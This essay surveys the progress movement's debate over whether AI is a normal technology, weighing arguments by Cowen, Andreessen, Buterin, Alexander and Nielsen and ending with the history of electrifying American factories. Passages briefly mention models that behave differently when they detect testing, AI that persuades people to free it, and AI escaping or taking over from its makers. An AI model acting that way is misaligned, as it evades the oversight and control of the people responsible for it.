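# Is AI different in kind from earlier technologies? The dispute among progress writers

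## The progress movement and what the dispute is about

The progress movement, or progress studies, is a loose network of writers, economists and company founders who study what causes technological and economic progress and want more of it. The name dates from 2019. Its members agree on many issues, including nuclear power and the reform of drug trials, but since 2023 they have argued in public about artificial intelligence (AI). Some hold the normal-technology view, that AI, however powerful, is the same kind of technology as steam power, electricity and the internet, and that people should understand and handle it as they did those. Others hold the AI-is-different view, that AI has at least one feature no earlier technology had, and that this feature makes the history of earlier technologies a poor guide to AI. The dispute is uncomfortable for the movement because it bases much of its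 advice on that history.

### Origins

In July 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published an article in *The Atlantic* proposing a single field for the study of progress. By progress they meant the mix of economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advance that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. Their main complaint, which Cowen extracted in Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019), was that knowledge about the causes of progress is scattered. Someone who wants to know how to find and train talented students must go to psychometricians for tests, to sociologists for networks and to economists for family background, and these people rarely attend the same conferences. Cowen and Collison also intended the field to include advocacy from the start. Technology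 Liberation Front's *What is Progress Studies?* (2019) quotes the passage in which they say it should "concoct policies and prescriptions".

The economist Diane Coyle (2019) described "a flurry of righteous indignation" among scholars in response to the idea. Many of them pointed to existing work. The idea spread anyway, mostly outside universities. Five years later, Collison remarked that progress studies had become more of a vibe than an academic field, according to the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional's *Be Embraced, Ye Millions*.

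The progress movement does have institutions. Jason Crawford, a technology entrepreneur, started a blog called The Roots of Progress in 2017 and launched it as a nonprofit in August 2021, according to EA Forum's *The Roots of Progress*. The Roots of Progress Institute now runs a fellowship for writers and a yearly conference in Berkeley, California. It planned for 400 people at the October 2026 conference, with AI and robotics as one of three tracks. The magazine Works in Progress, founded in 2020 and now part of Stripe, publishes on topics including economic growth, cities, medical research and transport. Collison lists its launch among the responses to the 2019 article.

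The progress movement is politically mixed. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, a published exchange with Collier, Crawford wrote that it includes libertarians who think economic growth is a moral imperative, left-leaning "supply-side progressives", right-leaning champions of "American dynamism", campaigners for more housing, and reformers of research institutions. He wrote that they all believe science, technology and growth are good and that there should be more of them.

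### Two beliefs about the past

The first belief is that progress slowed. Scott Alexander gives the usual account in *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Total factor productivity, roughly the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew fast for much of the early twentieth century, but its growth slowed around 1970. Alexander writes that people would now be twice as rich if the earlier rate had held. Cowen calls the period since then the Great Stagnation. Computers kept improving during it, but cars and jumbo jets changed little. Nobody knows the cause, but candidates include a change in public attitudes, over-regulation, and the exhaustion of the gains from a few big inventions such as electricity and mass production.

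Alexander is not certain that the break is real. One critic attributes most of the odd-looking trends that begin in 1971 to measurement error, because inflation changed character that year and distorts any series measured in dollars. Alexander finds this plausible but notes that the trend in energy use, which is not measured in dollars, changed at about the same time. Whether or not the break is real, the story has made the movement see progress as fragile. Crawford points out that inventive periods before the Industrial Revolution soon died out, and he sees no guarantee that this one will last.

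The second belief is that people who feared new technology in the past were mostly wrong. *Pessimism in Historical Perspective*, published by Human Progress, one of the groups that present the conference, collects examples. In 1914 a writer complained that "wireless telephones" would only ever benefit the privileged, and in the 1930s others feared that radio threatened democracy. The Pessimists Archive collects such fears systematically and recommends them as the best antidote to new ones. In *Why pessimism sounds smart*, published by The Roots of Progress, Crawford explains why he thinks pessimism still persuades people. He argues that optimists must bet on breakthroughs nobody can yet describe, so anyone who soberly sticks to proven technology will end up a pessimist.

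Nuclear power is a painful example for the progress movement. By Alexander's figures, it cost about $20 per megawatt-hour in the 1960s, in today's money, and $155 by 2019. Its supporters at the conference blamed regulators and environmentalists, and argued that cheap nuclear power could have prevented millions of deaths from coal pollution. Even Clara Collier, who argued the other side in the exchange with Crawford, calls American over-regulation of nuclear power a terrible mistake, though she says the fear behind it grew out of reasonable concerns about nuclear weapons.

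The record of false alarms is weaker evidence about the future than it looks. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) makes the obvious objection that past events do not settle what the next technology will do. The record is also selective, because a collection of moral panics includes only the alarms that proved false and leaves out justified ones, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. It still shows that people are easily alarmed and that a warning needs more behind it than unease, but it cannot show that every warning is false.

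### Why AI is awkward

Someone who holds both beliefs has good reason to welcome AI. It might end the stagnation. Cowen has suggested that the end may have begun, and AI is among the advances that impressed him. The warnings about AI also sound like warnings people have heard before. But someone who believes that technology remakes human life will find it hard to be sure that AI will do only good if it turns out as powerful as its admirers hope. And the old false alarms bear on AI only if it resembles the technologies that people were wrong to fear, and progress writers disagree about whether it does.

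The comparison with earlier technologies is also awkward for people who want to slow AI. Collier has heard people who work on AI safety ask whether their principles would have led them to delay the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. Anyone who would have allowed the printing press but would hold back AI has to explain how the two differ.

Alexander saw this unease at the movement's first conference, in 2024. Most of the people he talked to worried about safety, knew the argument that AI might rapidly improve itself, and did not know where it would lead, though he had half expected accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible. Most of these attendees supported AI anyway, "awkwardly", out of what he took to be a generic loyalty to progress. He parodied them as saying that AI could threaten the human race within ten years, and that if they fought hard they could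 cut that to five. He admitted to a little of the same impulse.

Alexander's account is one visitor's impression. He counted nobody, and he warned that he might have drifted towards the AI conversations without meaning to. The setting probably skewed the sample too. The conference was held at Lighthaven, whose owner also runs LessWrong, the rationalist community's forum, where people have long worried about AI. Ball, who also attended, noted that the crowd included rationalists and effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI). The crowd was not large either. The Roots of Progress Institute (2025) put the next year's meeting at over 350 people and described it as bigger than the first. Alexander also conceded, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 353*, that the event had left him too optimistic about solar power, but that error concerned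 what speakers told him about solar panels and does not show that he misread the mood.

Ball's account supports part of the picture. Although he thought poorly of the safety camp's early policy proposals, he called AI the most salient source of disagreement in the movement. One of his private conversations grew into an unplanned debate on whether AI could wipe out humanity, with what felt like 40 people watching. So worry about AI was common and respectable among these people in 2024. But Alexander's "most" describes the people he happened to meet and can't be read as a poll of the movement then, let alone now. A year later Anton Leicht, a fellow of the Roots of Progress Institute, still found a difference between the movement and accelerationism. His report in the institute's *AI Protopia* describes people who wanted to steer the future without forgetting what society had got right in the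 past.

### What AI might be, besides a general-purpose technology

Economists class the largest technologies as general-purpose technologies. By the standard criteria, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave in the 1990s, such a technology spreads to most sectors, improves over time so that its users' costs keep falling, and makes new products and processes easier to invent. Steam power, for example, was first used to pump water out of mines and later drove mills, trains and ships. Writers on either side of the dispute can put AI in this class, but they disagree about whether the class captures what is important about AI. Those who think it leaves this out cite three features.

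One is that AI can act as an agent. A tool acts only as its user directs, step by step, while an agent has or receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2025), in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, treats this as an open question. She calls the tool view, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend, a very reasonable starting point. It described nearly all AI in use when she spoke, in May 2025: a person opened an app, typed a question, read the answer and closed the app. If AI stays like that, the concern is who uses it and for what. But Toner also points to the strong commercial incentive to build systems that take on long, complicated tasks with little review. She mentions early signs that some models notice when they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which a smartphone does not do when someone drops it in water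 to see whether it survives. She also offers a middle possibility between tool and creature, that AI may come to resemble a market or a bureaucracy, which has no mind but keeps moving towards some outcome when nobody is attending to it.

A second feature is that AI could replace human inventors. This is a stronger claim than that AI helps people invent, which is already part of the definition of a general-purpose technology. Economists also recognize methods of invention, techniques that yield many inventions and so raise the output of research itself. Cross-breeding, for example, gave farmers many varieties of hybrid corn suited to different places. But breeders still chose what to cross and judged the results, and the stronger claim is that AI could do that part too. Corin Wagen, who runs the company Rowan Scientific and spoke at the 2025 conference, made a similar distinction in an essay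 that the Roots of Progress Institute excerpted. He thought it inevitable that AI would change scientific programming, simulation and literature search, but he called "AI scientists", systems that explore on their own, speculative. Mathematics has since moved quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude, together with a person, Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026).

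The third feature is self-improvement. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Toner gives a modest early example, in which Google used a system built on its own language models to find better algorithms, and these sped up the training of one of its models by 1%. Whether such gains compound depends on bottlenecks, the steps that AI does not speed up and that therefore limit the speed of the whole process. Toner's candidates were the human checking that error-prone AI needs, the judgement to pick promising research, and experiments that have to run at the pace of the real world. She did not claim to know whether AI could take over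 those steps. Her figures are now old. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, Anthropic has since told investors that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

### When a difference counts

"Different in kind" is a slippery phrase, because every important technology has something new about it. Radio put one voice into a million homes at once, which nothing before it had done, and people still treat radio as a normal technology. For a difference to matter in this dispute, the feature behind it has to survive three questions:

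1. Does AI have it?
2. Did earlier technologies lack it?
3. Does it break the lessons that people draw from the history of those technologies?

A feature can be true of AI without setting it apart from earlier technologies. Researchers often remark that engineers grow AI systems rather than build them, and Toner lists this among the things that make AI different. Smartphone makers know what each component does, whereas the makers of a language model run data through an optimisation process that adjusts billions of numbers, then test the result to find out what they have produced. This distinguishes AI from smartphones, but less so from crops and livestock, which farmers bred for thousands of years without knowing how heredity worked. They too found out what they had produced by watching how it turned out. Toner herself compares AI to plants, animals and bacteria. A writer could reply that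 AI is "grown" in a more troubling way than wheat, but that argument would depend on some other feature, perhaps what the system can do once it is running, and that feature would need to be examined.

The oldest lesson relevant to the third question is that diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, has taken decades after invention. Jovanovic (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, dates the American electrification era from 1894 to 1930 and the era of information technology from 1971, and finds that productivity growth slowed at the start of both. If AI spreads as slowly, there will be time to notice problems and fix them. The lesson would not hold for AI if some feature let it do the slow part of adoption, for instance by reorganising a firm's work around itself.

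Earlier technologies also remained under human control. Machines have killed many people, through accidents and in the hands of other people, but a loom or a power station never pursued an aim of its own against its owner's wishes. People could make mistakes with a technology, learn from them and try again. This kind of trial and error depends on the technology not acting to escape correction.

The last lesson is that new work appears for people. An essay from the London School of Economics (LSE) on the history of anxieties about automation stresses that the fear of machines leaving workers with nothing to do is very old, and its authors see little reason to doubt that workers can adjust again. In the past, however, workers adjusted by moving from tasks that machines took over to tasks that machines could not do, including many that had not existed before. An AI that could learn the new tasks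 as quickly and cheaply as people would remove that way of adjusting, even if it arrived slowly and did exactly what its owners told it.

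## The 2023 essays by Cowen, Andreessen and Buterin

Technology optimists first split over AI in public in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. In March, Tyler Cowen published a post about existential risk (risk to humanity's survival). Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), followed with an essay in June and a manifesto in October. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, responded to Andreessen in November.

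All three expected AI to change the world enormously. Cowen compared it to the printing press and fire, and Andreessen thought it would probably matter more than electricity. They disagreed about whether people would stay in control of it, and whether the history of earlier inventions helps predict that.

### Cowen and the printing press

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, Cowen (2023) describes recent American life as unusually calm. For as long as most of his readers can remember, he argues, the United States has dominated much of the world and kept its citizens fairly safe, and no truly radical technology has arrived. He thinks AI will end the lull in technology, and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end the period of American dominance and safety. The economics writer Noah Smith praised the post the next day but disagreed about the lull, because he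 thought radical technological change had been under way for more than a decade.

Cowen then argues that Gutenberg's printing press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also brought the world the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He suspects it contributed to the Wars of Religion too. Nobody at the time had any real idea it would have these effects, just as nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era knew what coal and oil would bring. Yet he thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press. He says the same of fire, though a cautious person could have validly objected that it burns people.

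He concludes that nobody can foresee where AI will lead in the medium or long run. He recommends "radical agnosticism" and considers every specific scenario unlikely, including extinction. He also distrusts the way people reason themselves into alarm. He argues that destroying is easier than creating, so it is easier to tell a story in which everything ends than one in which a complicated society holds together, and that people who argue about the far future for long enough grow gloomy. He still supports research on alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

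Cowen's argument relies on unpredictability, which AI shares with printing and fire, so he is right that AI is not new in this respect. But unpredictability doesn't support his claim that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, which is a long-run forecast of the sort he says nobody can make. He could reply that he is judging by how printing and fire turned out. That reply would assume that AI belongs with printing and fire, which is the point in dispute, and he chose those examples already knowing that they ended well.

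### The alien starship

Scott Alexander replied on his blog in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog). The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The outcome would be extremely uncertain, and nobody would find that reassuring.

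Alexander says he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tries several. Perhaps Cowen means that things hardly ever kill humanity, so people should keep their estimate of the risk low until someone produces strong evidence. But that estimate depends on which past events they count. By Alexander's rough count, there have been a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, which gives a rate of about 0%. But a more intelligent species has also succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo habilis* succeeded australopithecus. He says the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which gives a rate of about 100%. Cowen never explains why the list of inventions is the right one.

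Alexander's list of species is weaker than he makes it look, because early humans partly turned into their successors by ordinary descent. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point to Zvi Mowshowitz in an exchange about AI, asking whether our ancestors of a million years ago are "extinct" just because we are quite different from them. Still, Alexander only has to show that there is a second list AI could belong on, and the list of species is enough for that.

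Or perhaps Cowen is counting scenarios, so that if AI could turn out in a hundred ways and one of them is fatal, the risk is 1%. Alexander applies this reasoning to the aliens, who might be scientists, missionaries, long dead, or on their way to colonise Venus. Anyone can halve the estimated risk by thinking up twice as many scenarios, so the estimate depends only on how many they imagine. Treating a danger as zero until someone proves it is no better. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors told people there was "no evidence" that the virus spread between humans, when they meant that nobody had done a study.

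Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33% and asks for Cowen's number, since "distant possibility" could mean 1% or a third. He adds that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This rule has the same flaw he has just exposed in counting scenarios, because the answer depends on how people divide up the future. They get 50% if they divide it into "AI kills everyone" and "AI doesn't", but 1% if they divide it into a hundred stories, and if they are totally uncertain they have no reason to prefer either division. So neither man can derive a probability from uncertainty alone. Alexander's main objection still holds, because it requires only that not knowing is no reason for calm.

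Cowen has a better argument, which Alexander does not address. He expects to be asked whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and he answers that nobody can stay on the ground. In his view, the calm period is ending anyway, so people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and with AI they at least get some benefit. If Americans wait, they may get a Chinese version of the same problem, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement.

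This shows that standing still isn't an option, but not that every speed is equally risky. The prospect of a war over Taiwan is no reason to take on a separate danger. In appealing to China, Cowen also assumes that whoever builds AI will control it. If AI could escape its makers, building it first would be worth much less. So this argument too depends on AI being like earlier technologies in one respect, that it stays under its owners' control, and Cowen doesn't argue for that.

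Cowen has kept to this position in interviews. In the May 2023 EconTalk podcast episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power to address a risk that is far from certain. In an interview that the Stanford blog Book Haven picked up, he told Jon Baskin of the magazine *The Point* that he had "never been convinced" AI would rise up and destroy the world.

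### Andreessen and the toaster

Andreessen (2023) argues for the claim about control that Cowen assumes. *Why AI Will Save the World* defines AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control as they do every other technology. Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that animals evolved over billions of years to fight for survival, while AI is mathematics and code running on computers. In his view, AI has no wants or goals because it isn't alive, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. Rachel Shin (2023) reported in *Fortune* that he told the technology writer Ben Thompson he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

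Andreessen argues that only living things have goals, AI isn't alive, and therefore AI can't have the goal of harming anyone. The argument depends on the first premise, which is plausible if a goal is something felt, like hunger. But the people he is answering need only a weaker sense of the word, in which a system has a goal if it picks its actions by how well they lead to some outcome. A chess program has a goal in this sense, though it isn't alive and wants nothing. People don't fear it, since its moves affect only the game. Andreessen's argument may show that AI will never hate anyone, but it leaves open whether a system with a badly chosen target and wide access to the world could do great harm.

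He also conflates ownership with control. A dog can bite a neighbour even though it has an owner, and the law holds owners responsible for such harm partly because owning something doesn't guarantee control of it.

Andreessen's account fairly described the AI of June 2023, which people used as a tool. But he presents it as a permanent fact about software, which fits poorly with his own hopes for AI. He expects every child to have an AI tutor throughout childhood, and every general and head of government to have an AI adviser. Later in the essay he calls AI "highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world". The more decisions people hand over to it, the less accurately "controlled by people" describes what happens from day to day.

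In notes in the margins of the essay, the humanities scholar Alan Jacobs complained that Andreessen calls AI infinitely compassionate when listing its benefits but just code when anyone raises a danger. Jacobs himself finds the claim that AI could kill everyone implausible, but he objects that Andreessen promised to take it on its merits and then mostly called its supporters a cult.

One of Andreessen's complaints was fair in 2023. He asked people worried about AI for a testable hypothesis and a way to know when AI was getting into a danger zone, and wrote that they mostly answered, "You can't prove it won't happen!" The same demand applies to him, but he doesn't say how he would recognise that an AI had begun to pursue goals, because he thinks it can't happen.

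He makes a similar argument about jobs. People have feared machines since the mechanical loom, he writes, and each time the economy ended up with more jobs at higher wages. Machines make goods cheaper, buyers spend what they save on other things, and the makers of those things hire people. He also considers an AI that replaces all existing human labour. Prices would then fall almost to zero, he argues, demand would soar, and entrepreneurs would hire "as many people and AI as they could". If AI took the new jobs too, the cycle would repeat.

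The last step is the weak one, because displaced workers have always moved to tasks that machines couldn't do, and the AI he describes would leave no such tasks. Andreessen could argue that AI will never be that capable, or that there will never be enough of it to do all the work, but in this passage he has granted for the sake of argument that it replaces everyone.

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed on 16 October. Jones (2023) counted 5,200 words in 15 parts, with line breaks like a poem's. In it Andreessen calls AI a "philosopher's stone" that can cure illnesses and stop pandemics, and he writes that impeding it is a form of murder, as 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* reported. His argument is that if AI is delayed, people will die whom it would have saved. But delay increases deaths overall only if AI saves more people than it kills,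 so in calling it murder Andreessen assumes that the June essay was right.

His firm still promotes both pieces. On 1 January 2026 it reissued the podcast version of the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. It has also reissued the June 2023 conversation, and in its notes to that conversation the firm repeats the claim that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced.

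### Why optimists resist an exception

Mowshowitz agrees with Cowen and Andreessen about housing, energy and most other things, and he couldn't understand why such intelligent people were making what he thought were bizarrely poor arguments about AI. He offered a theory in *The Dial of Progress*, a June 2023 essay that he discussed that month on EconTalk (2023). He imagined a single dial that sets how freely people in a society can try new things. Turning it up brings more houses, power stations and medicines, but also more accidents, and turning it down reduces all of these. Someone who believes in the dial may privately think that AI deserves special care. But they will also think that the public can't grasp a call for progress in everything except AI, and that any warning about AI turns the dial down for everything. They therefore promote progress in every field, including AI.

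Mowshowitz thinks they fight hardest over AI because they are losing everywhere else and see AI as their last good hope.

Both men have written things that support the theory. In March 2020 Hanson proposed letting small groups choose to catch the coronavirus deliberately, in isolation, to limit the total harm. Cowen told him that in practice the proposal would amount to letting the virus spread, because "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". In the June essay, Andreessen writes about limits on speech that "the slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He argues that once a country has a system for banning even plainly terrible content, officials and activists will use it on whatever they dislike, and he expects the same with AI. Someone who believes this has a reason to oppose even a well-aimed restriction.

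But people often make narrow exceptions. One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that most people want superweapons regulated and don't think of them as "progress". Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer at the Astera Institute, lists asbestos, DDT and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer among the technologies people gave up, even where whole industries profited from them. Chemistry continued despite these bans. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the theory leaves room for some nuance, and Cowen's grants for alignment research are an example.

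The theory is about the politics of AI and doesn't depend on any feature of the technology. If it is right, it explains why optimists might defend a weak argument, but their arguments would still need answering. It is also hard to check from outside. Another reader thought Cowen and Andreessen were engaged in ordinary motivated reasoning and had reached their conclusions well before they looked closely at the arguments. The published essays fit that explanation about as well.

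### Buterin's exception

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* came out at the end of November and was 10,000 words long. Fortune (2023) presented it as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. The two men agree on almost every technology except AI. Buterin thinks that the benefits of technology are huge, that they far outweigh the harms wherever anyone can measure both, and that even a decade's delay is very harmful. He blames the fear of overpopulation for China's one-child policy and for forced sterilisations in India. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, he described a chart from the essay that plots life expectancy in several countries. The effects of the great wars and China's Great Leap Forward are visible on the chart, but the overall rise is larger than any of them.

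Buterin's exception for AI therefore can't come from a general suspicion of technology. He makes it under the heading "AI is fundamentally different from other tech, and it is worth being uniquely careful". Nielsen (2023) goes through it passage by passage in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*.

Buterin starts by suggesting that we think of AI as a new type of mind, with a serious chance of overtaking human mental abilities and becoming the planet's new dominant species, whereas people who dismiss worries about AI class it as "just another technology". He says that very few things belong to the class he proposes, and that those that do have often treated their predecessors unkindly. The two classes match Alexander's two lists, but Buterin explains why he takes the second seriously. He told 80,000 Hours that AI "has absolutely been a tool" so far, and that he was going by the trend.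 AI kept passing the tests that people had proposed as the mark of humanity, including, he thought, the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

That trend is in ability, so Andreessen could accept all of it and reply that a very able tool is still a tool. Buterin cannot show that a clever machine would be a rival species without some reason why it would end up in charge.

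Buterin's next argument, about extinction, doesn't supply one. He calls extinction "(almost) the worst possible" outcome, but he also calls the argument a speculative hypothesis and warns against stories with many steps. He put the chance of an outcome that bad at around 10% in 2023 and at 8% or 9% in the 2024 interview, partly because AI seemed to have improved less in the year to March 2024 than in the year before. Judging by the mathematical proofs of 2026, any slowdown did not last.

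He then asks whether people would like a future with superintelligent AI, supposing everyone survives. Looking for one he would want to live in, he considers Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in comfort and vast AIs called Minds run everything. He finds that even there, the human characters mostly carry out the Minds' plans.

Buterin argues that a person giving orders to a superintelligent machine would know and understand less than the machine. Where there is any competition, he argues, societies that let the machines decide will outperform those that insist on human control. The machines might also persuade people to free them. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and thinks they could persuade the child to sign a paper releasing them. He thinks the world could end up with humans as the machines' pets and find that state very hard to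 leave.

The point about competition is the best argument in the section. It holds even if no machine resents people or comes alive. Each company or army hands a few more decisions to machines because the ones that do so win, and eventually people own everything but decide very little. Earlier technologies didn't let people hand over decisions in this way, since a factory owner who bought a better engine still had to decide what to make.

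Nielsen offers chess as a counterexample to Buterin's argument. Computers play far better than people and the game is fiercely competitive, yet humans still run it and hold the world championship. He grants that the argument has "some core truth" but thinks its scope is narrower than it seems. Chess favors Nielsen's case, however, because the championship is for people and fans want to watch people. A firm buying freight or software usually doesn't care who produced the result. Chess does show that people can keep a place for themselves by making a rule, and a government could similarly require human sign-off for certain decisions. Such a rule would put any country that adopted it alone at a disadvantage, which is Buterin's point about competition.

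Nielsen also remarks that people are already subject to systems larger than any individual. In his view, people who justify building advanced AI on the grounds that China might otherwise get there first have already given up much of their freedom to choose to such a system. Cowen had offered more or less that justification in March.

### AI that obeys

Buterin's next argument works even if Andreessen is right about everything so far, and AI never has a goal of its own and always does what its owner asks. Rulers have always needed police to watch the population and soldiers to fight, and these people get tired, miss things and sometimes refuse. AI could replace them. Buterin notes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and fears that the same methods would let an elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country. A government can already let a protest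 go ahead and use cameras to find the participants afterwards, which he says happens in Russia. With an army of robots, he writes, a dictator could get drunk, get angry at people on Twitter and send an invasion fleet over the border, all within two hours.

Earlier technologies partly shared this feature. Buterin himself says that modern transport helped to make the totalitarian empires of the 1940s possible. But those empires still needed millions of people to do their work. If machines can do that work, one of the oldest limits on tyranny disappears, even if every machine obeys. AI would still be "controlled by people" if five people used it to control everybody else.

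Andreessen's June essay contains a reply of sorts, in the part about inequality. The owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everyone, he argues, so AI will spread to the whole world as phones and radios did. Buterin calls a world with many AIs in many hands "polytheistic", and he likes the idea better than one AI under one government. So did his Twitter followers. He asked them in nine polls whether they would rather have advanced AI arrive a decade late for everyone or have a single group monopolise it with a ten-year head start. Delay won all nine. (Nielsen points out that people who follow the inventor of a decentralised currency system would say that.)

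Buterin doubts that the balance would last. Many markets end in natural monopolies, and self-improvement could make things worse, as he explained to 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, one that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away. For example, if each AI's percentage growth rate doubles whenever its ability doubles, the AI that started 10% ahead will be eleven times as able as its rival by the time the rival has grown tenfold. In Buterin's worst case, the first AI to make some big discovery uses it to make all the other big discoveries and takes over.

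Nielsen thinks Buterin is probably right about this. No earlier technology improved itself in this way, so AI would clearly be different if it did. But the arithmetic shows only what would follow from that kind of growth. In 2023, Buterin had little evidence on whether AI research would speed up like that or run into bottlenecks that hold the leader back while others catch up.

Buterin's own proposal is "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential and "acc" for acceleration. He argues that people should keep building, but favour technologies that protect over ones that help attackers. For superintelligence, he suggests that humans gradually merge with AI, first through better tools and later through brain-computer interfaces, so that human judgement stays in every step. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, thought the essay might be the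 only one to win approving retweets from both Andreessen and an account devoted to warnings about AI. Wiblin put to him the cynical explanation that everyone liked it because it took no side. Buterin replied that policy has more than one dimension, and that people who want to build need to hear what they should build. Andreessen's firm has since published a debate between Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist, on who controls AI acceleration.

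Nielsen admires d/acc but doubts that it is enough, because protection has historically been unprofitable and Buterin doesn't explain what would change that. He worries more about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and that anyone could make cheaply if they knew how. People have dealt well with many dangers, such as the hole in the ozone layer, by noticing the harm and then controlling its cause. That doesn't work for a technology that one person could use once to end civilisation. He thinks that if such recipes exist, the only sensible policy is not to discover them.

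Nobody knows whether they do. Chemistry or biology could produce one without AI, so the danger isn't specific to AI. But an AI that does the work of inventors would discover both good and bad possibilities faster, and it could do so while following its owner's instructions exactly.

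## Electricity in American factories

Supporters of the normal-technology view most often compare AI to electricity, which spread slowly through American factories between the 1880s and the 1920s. Economic historians have studied this case closely. Inventors had working motors and power stations in the 1880s, but factories as a whole showed little benefit for almost forty years.

The economist Paul David made the case famous in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). He wanted to explain why productivity was growing so slowly when offices were full of computers, a puzzle Robert Solow had summed up in a well-known joke in 1987. The progress writer James Pethokoukis quotes David's answer at length in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023). David pointed out that the first microprocessor was about as old in 1990 as Edison's light bulb and his first power stations in New York and London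 had been in 1900. At that time only 3% of homes had electric light, and motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, so anyone judging electricity by its results would have been disappointed.

Pethokoukis was writing two months after the release of ChatGPT, and he thought the productivity boom of the 1990s had made David look prescient.

### One large motor

Warren Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the change to electricity from what engineers wrote at the time. Before electricity, a factory usually had a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned a metal shaft, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion from this line shaft to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to it. The whole system turned from morning to night, even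 when few machines were in use. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and a breakdown could stop an entire factory.

Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and electricity probably first ran factory machinery in 1883. Most early adopters replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through belts and pulleys. This arrangement was useful if a mill wanted power from a distant river, or needed so little power that the alternative was a small, wasteful steam engine. Large factories gained almost nothing from it, because the drive shafts still wasted most of the energy they had wasted before, and a big steam engine could still turn them more cheaply.

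Saving power did little to lower a factory's costs. During the 1890s some manufacturers split their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, and typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so even a 25% saving in fuel lowered total costs by less than 1%.

### A motor for every machine

The big gain came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement engineers called unit drive. But together the motors needed five to seven times the capacity of a single shared motor, because each had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, and the equipment usually cost somewhat more.

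Unit drive got rid of the shafts. Owners could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, so workers spent less time carrying material back and forth. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been. Skylights became practical, and the air was cleaner without belts stirring up greasy dust. If a motor failed, only one machine stopped. Roofs could be lighter because they no longer held up heavy shafting, and owners could build on a single storey and add to the building without halting production.

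In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that with electric motors, output often rose by 20 to 30% or more using the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts speaking at engineering societies, so the typical gain may well have been smaller. Still, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts they replaced.

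So leading engineers understood the benefit by 1901, but it took most factories another two decades to get it. Devine gives the share of factory power capacity that was electric:

| Year | Electric share |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | about 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

These figures include motors that merely turned old shafts, and nobody collected figures for unit drive alone. Devine infers from technical debates and textbooks that unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War.

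*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes much of the delay to old factories that still worked. An owner with a sound multi-storey building and a good steam engine would lose money by scrapping them, even if a new plant would be better. The machines also had to change. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to take individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Electricity from power companies did not become cheap and widely available until the 1910s. The share of factory motor capacity that ran on purchased power rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919.

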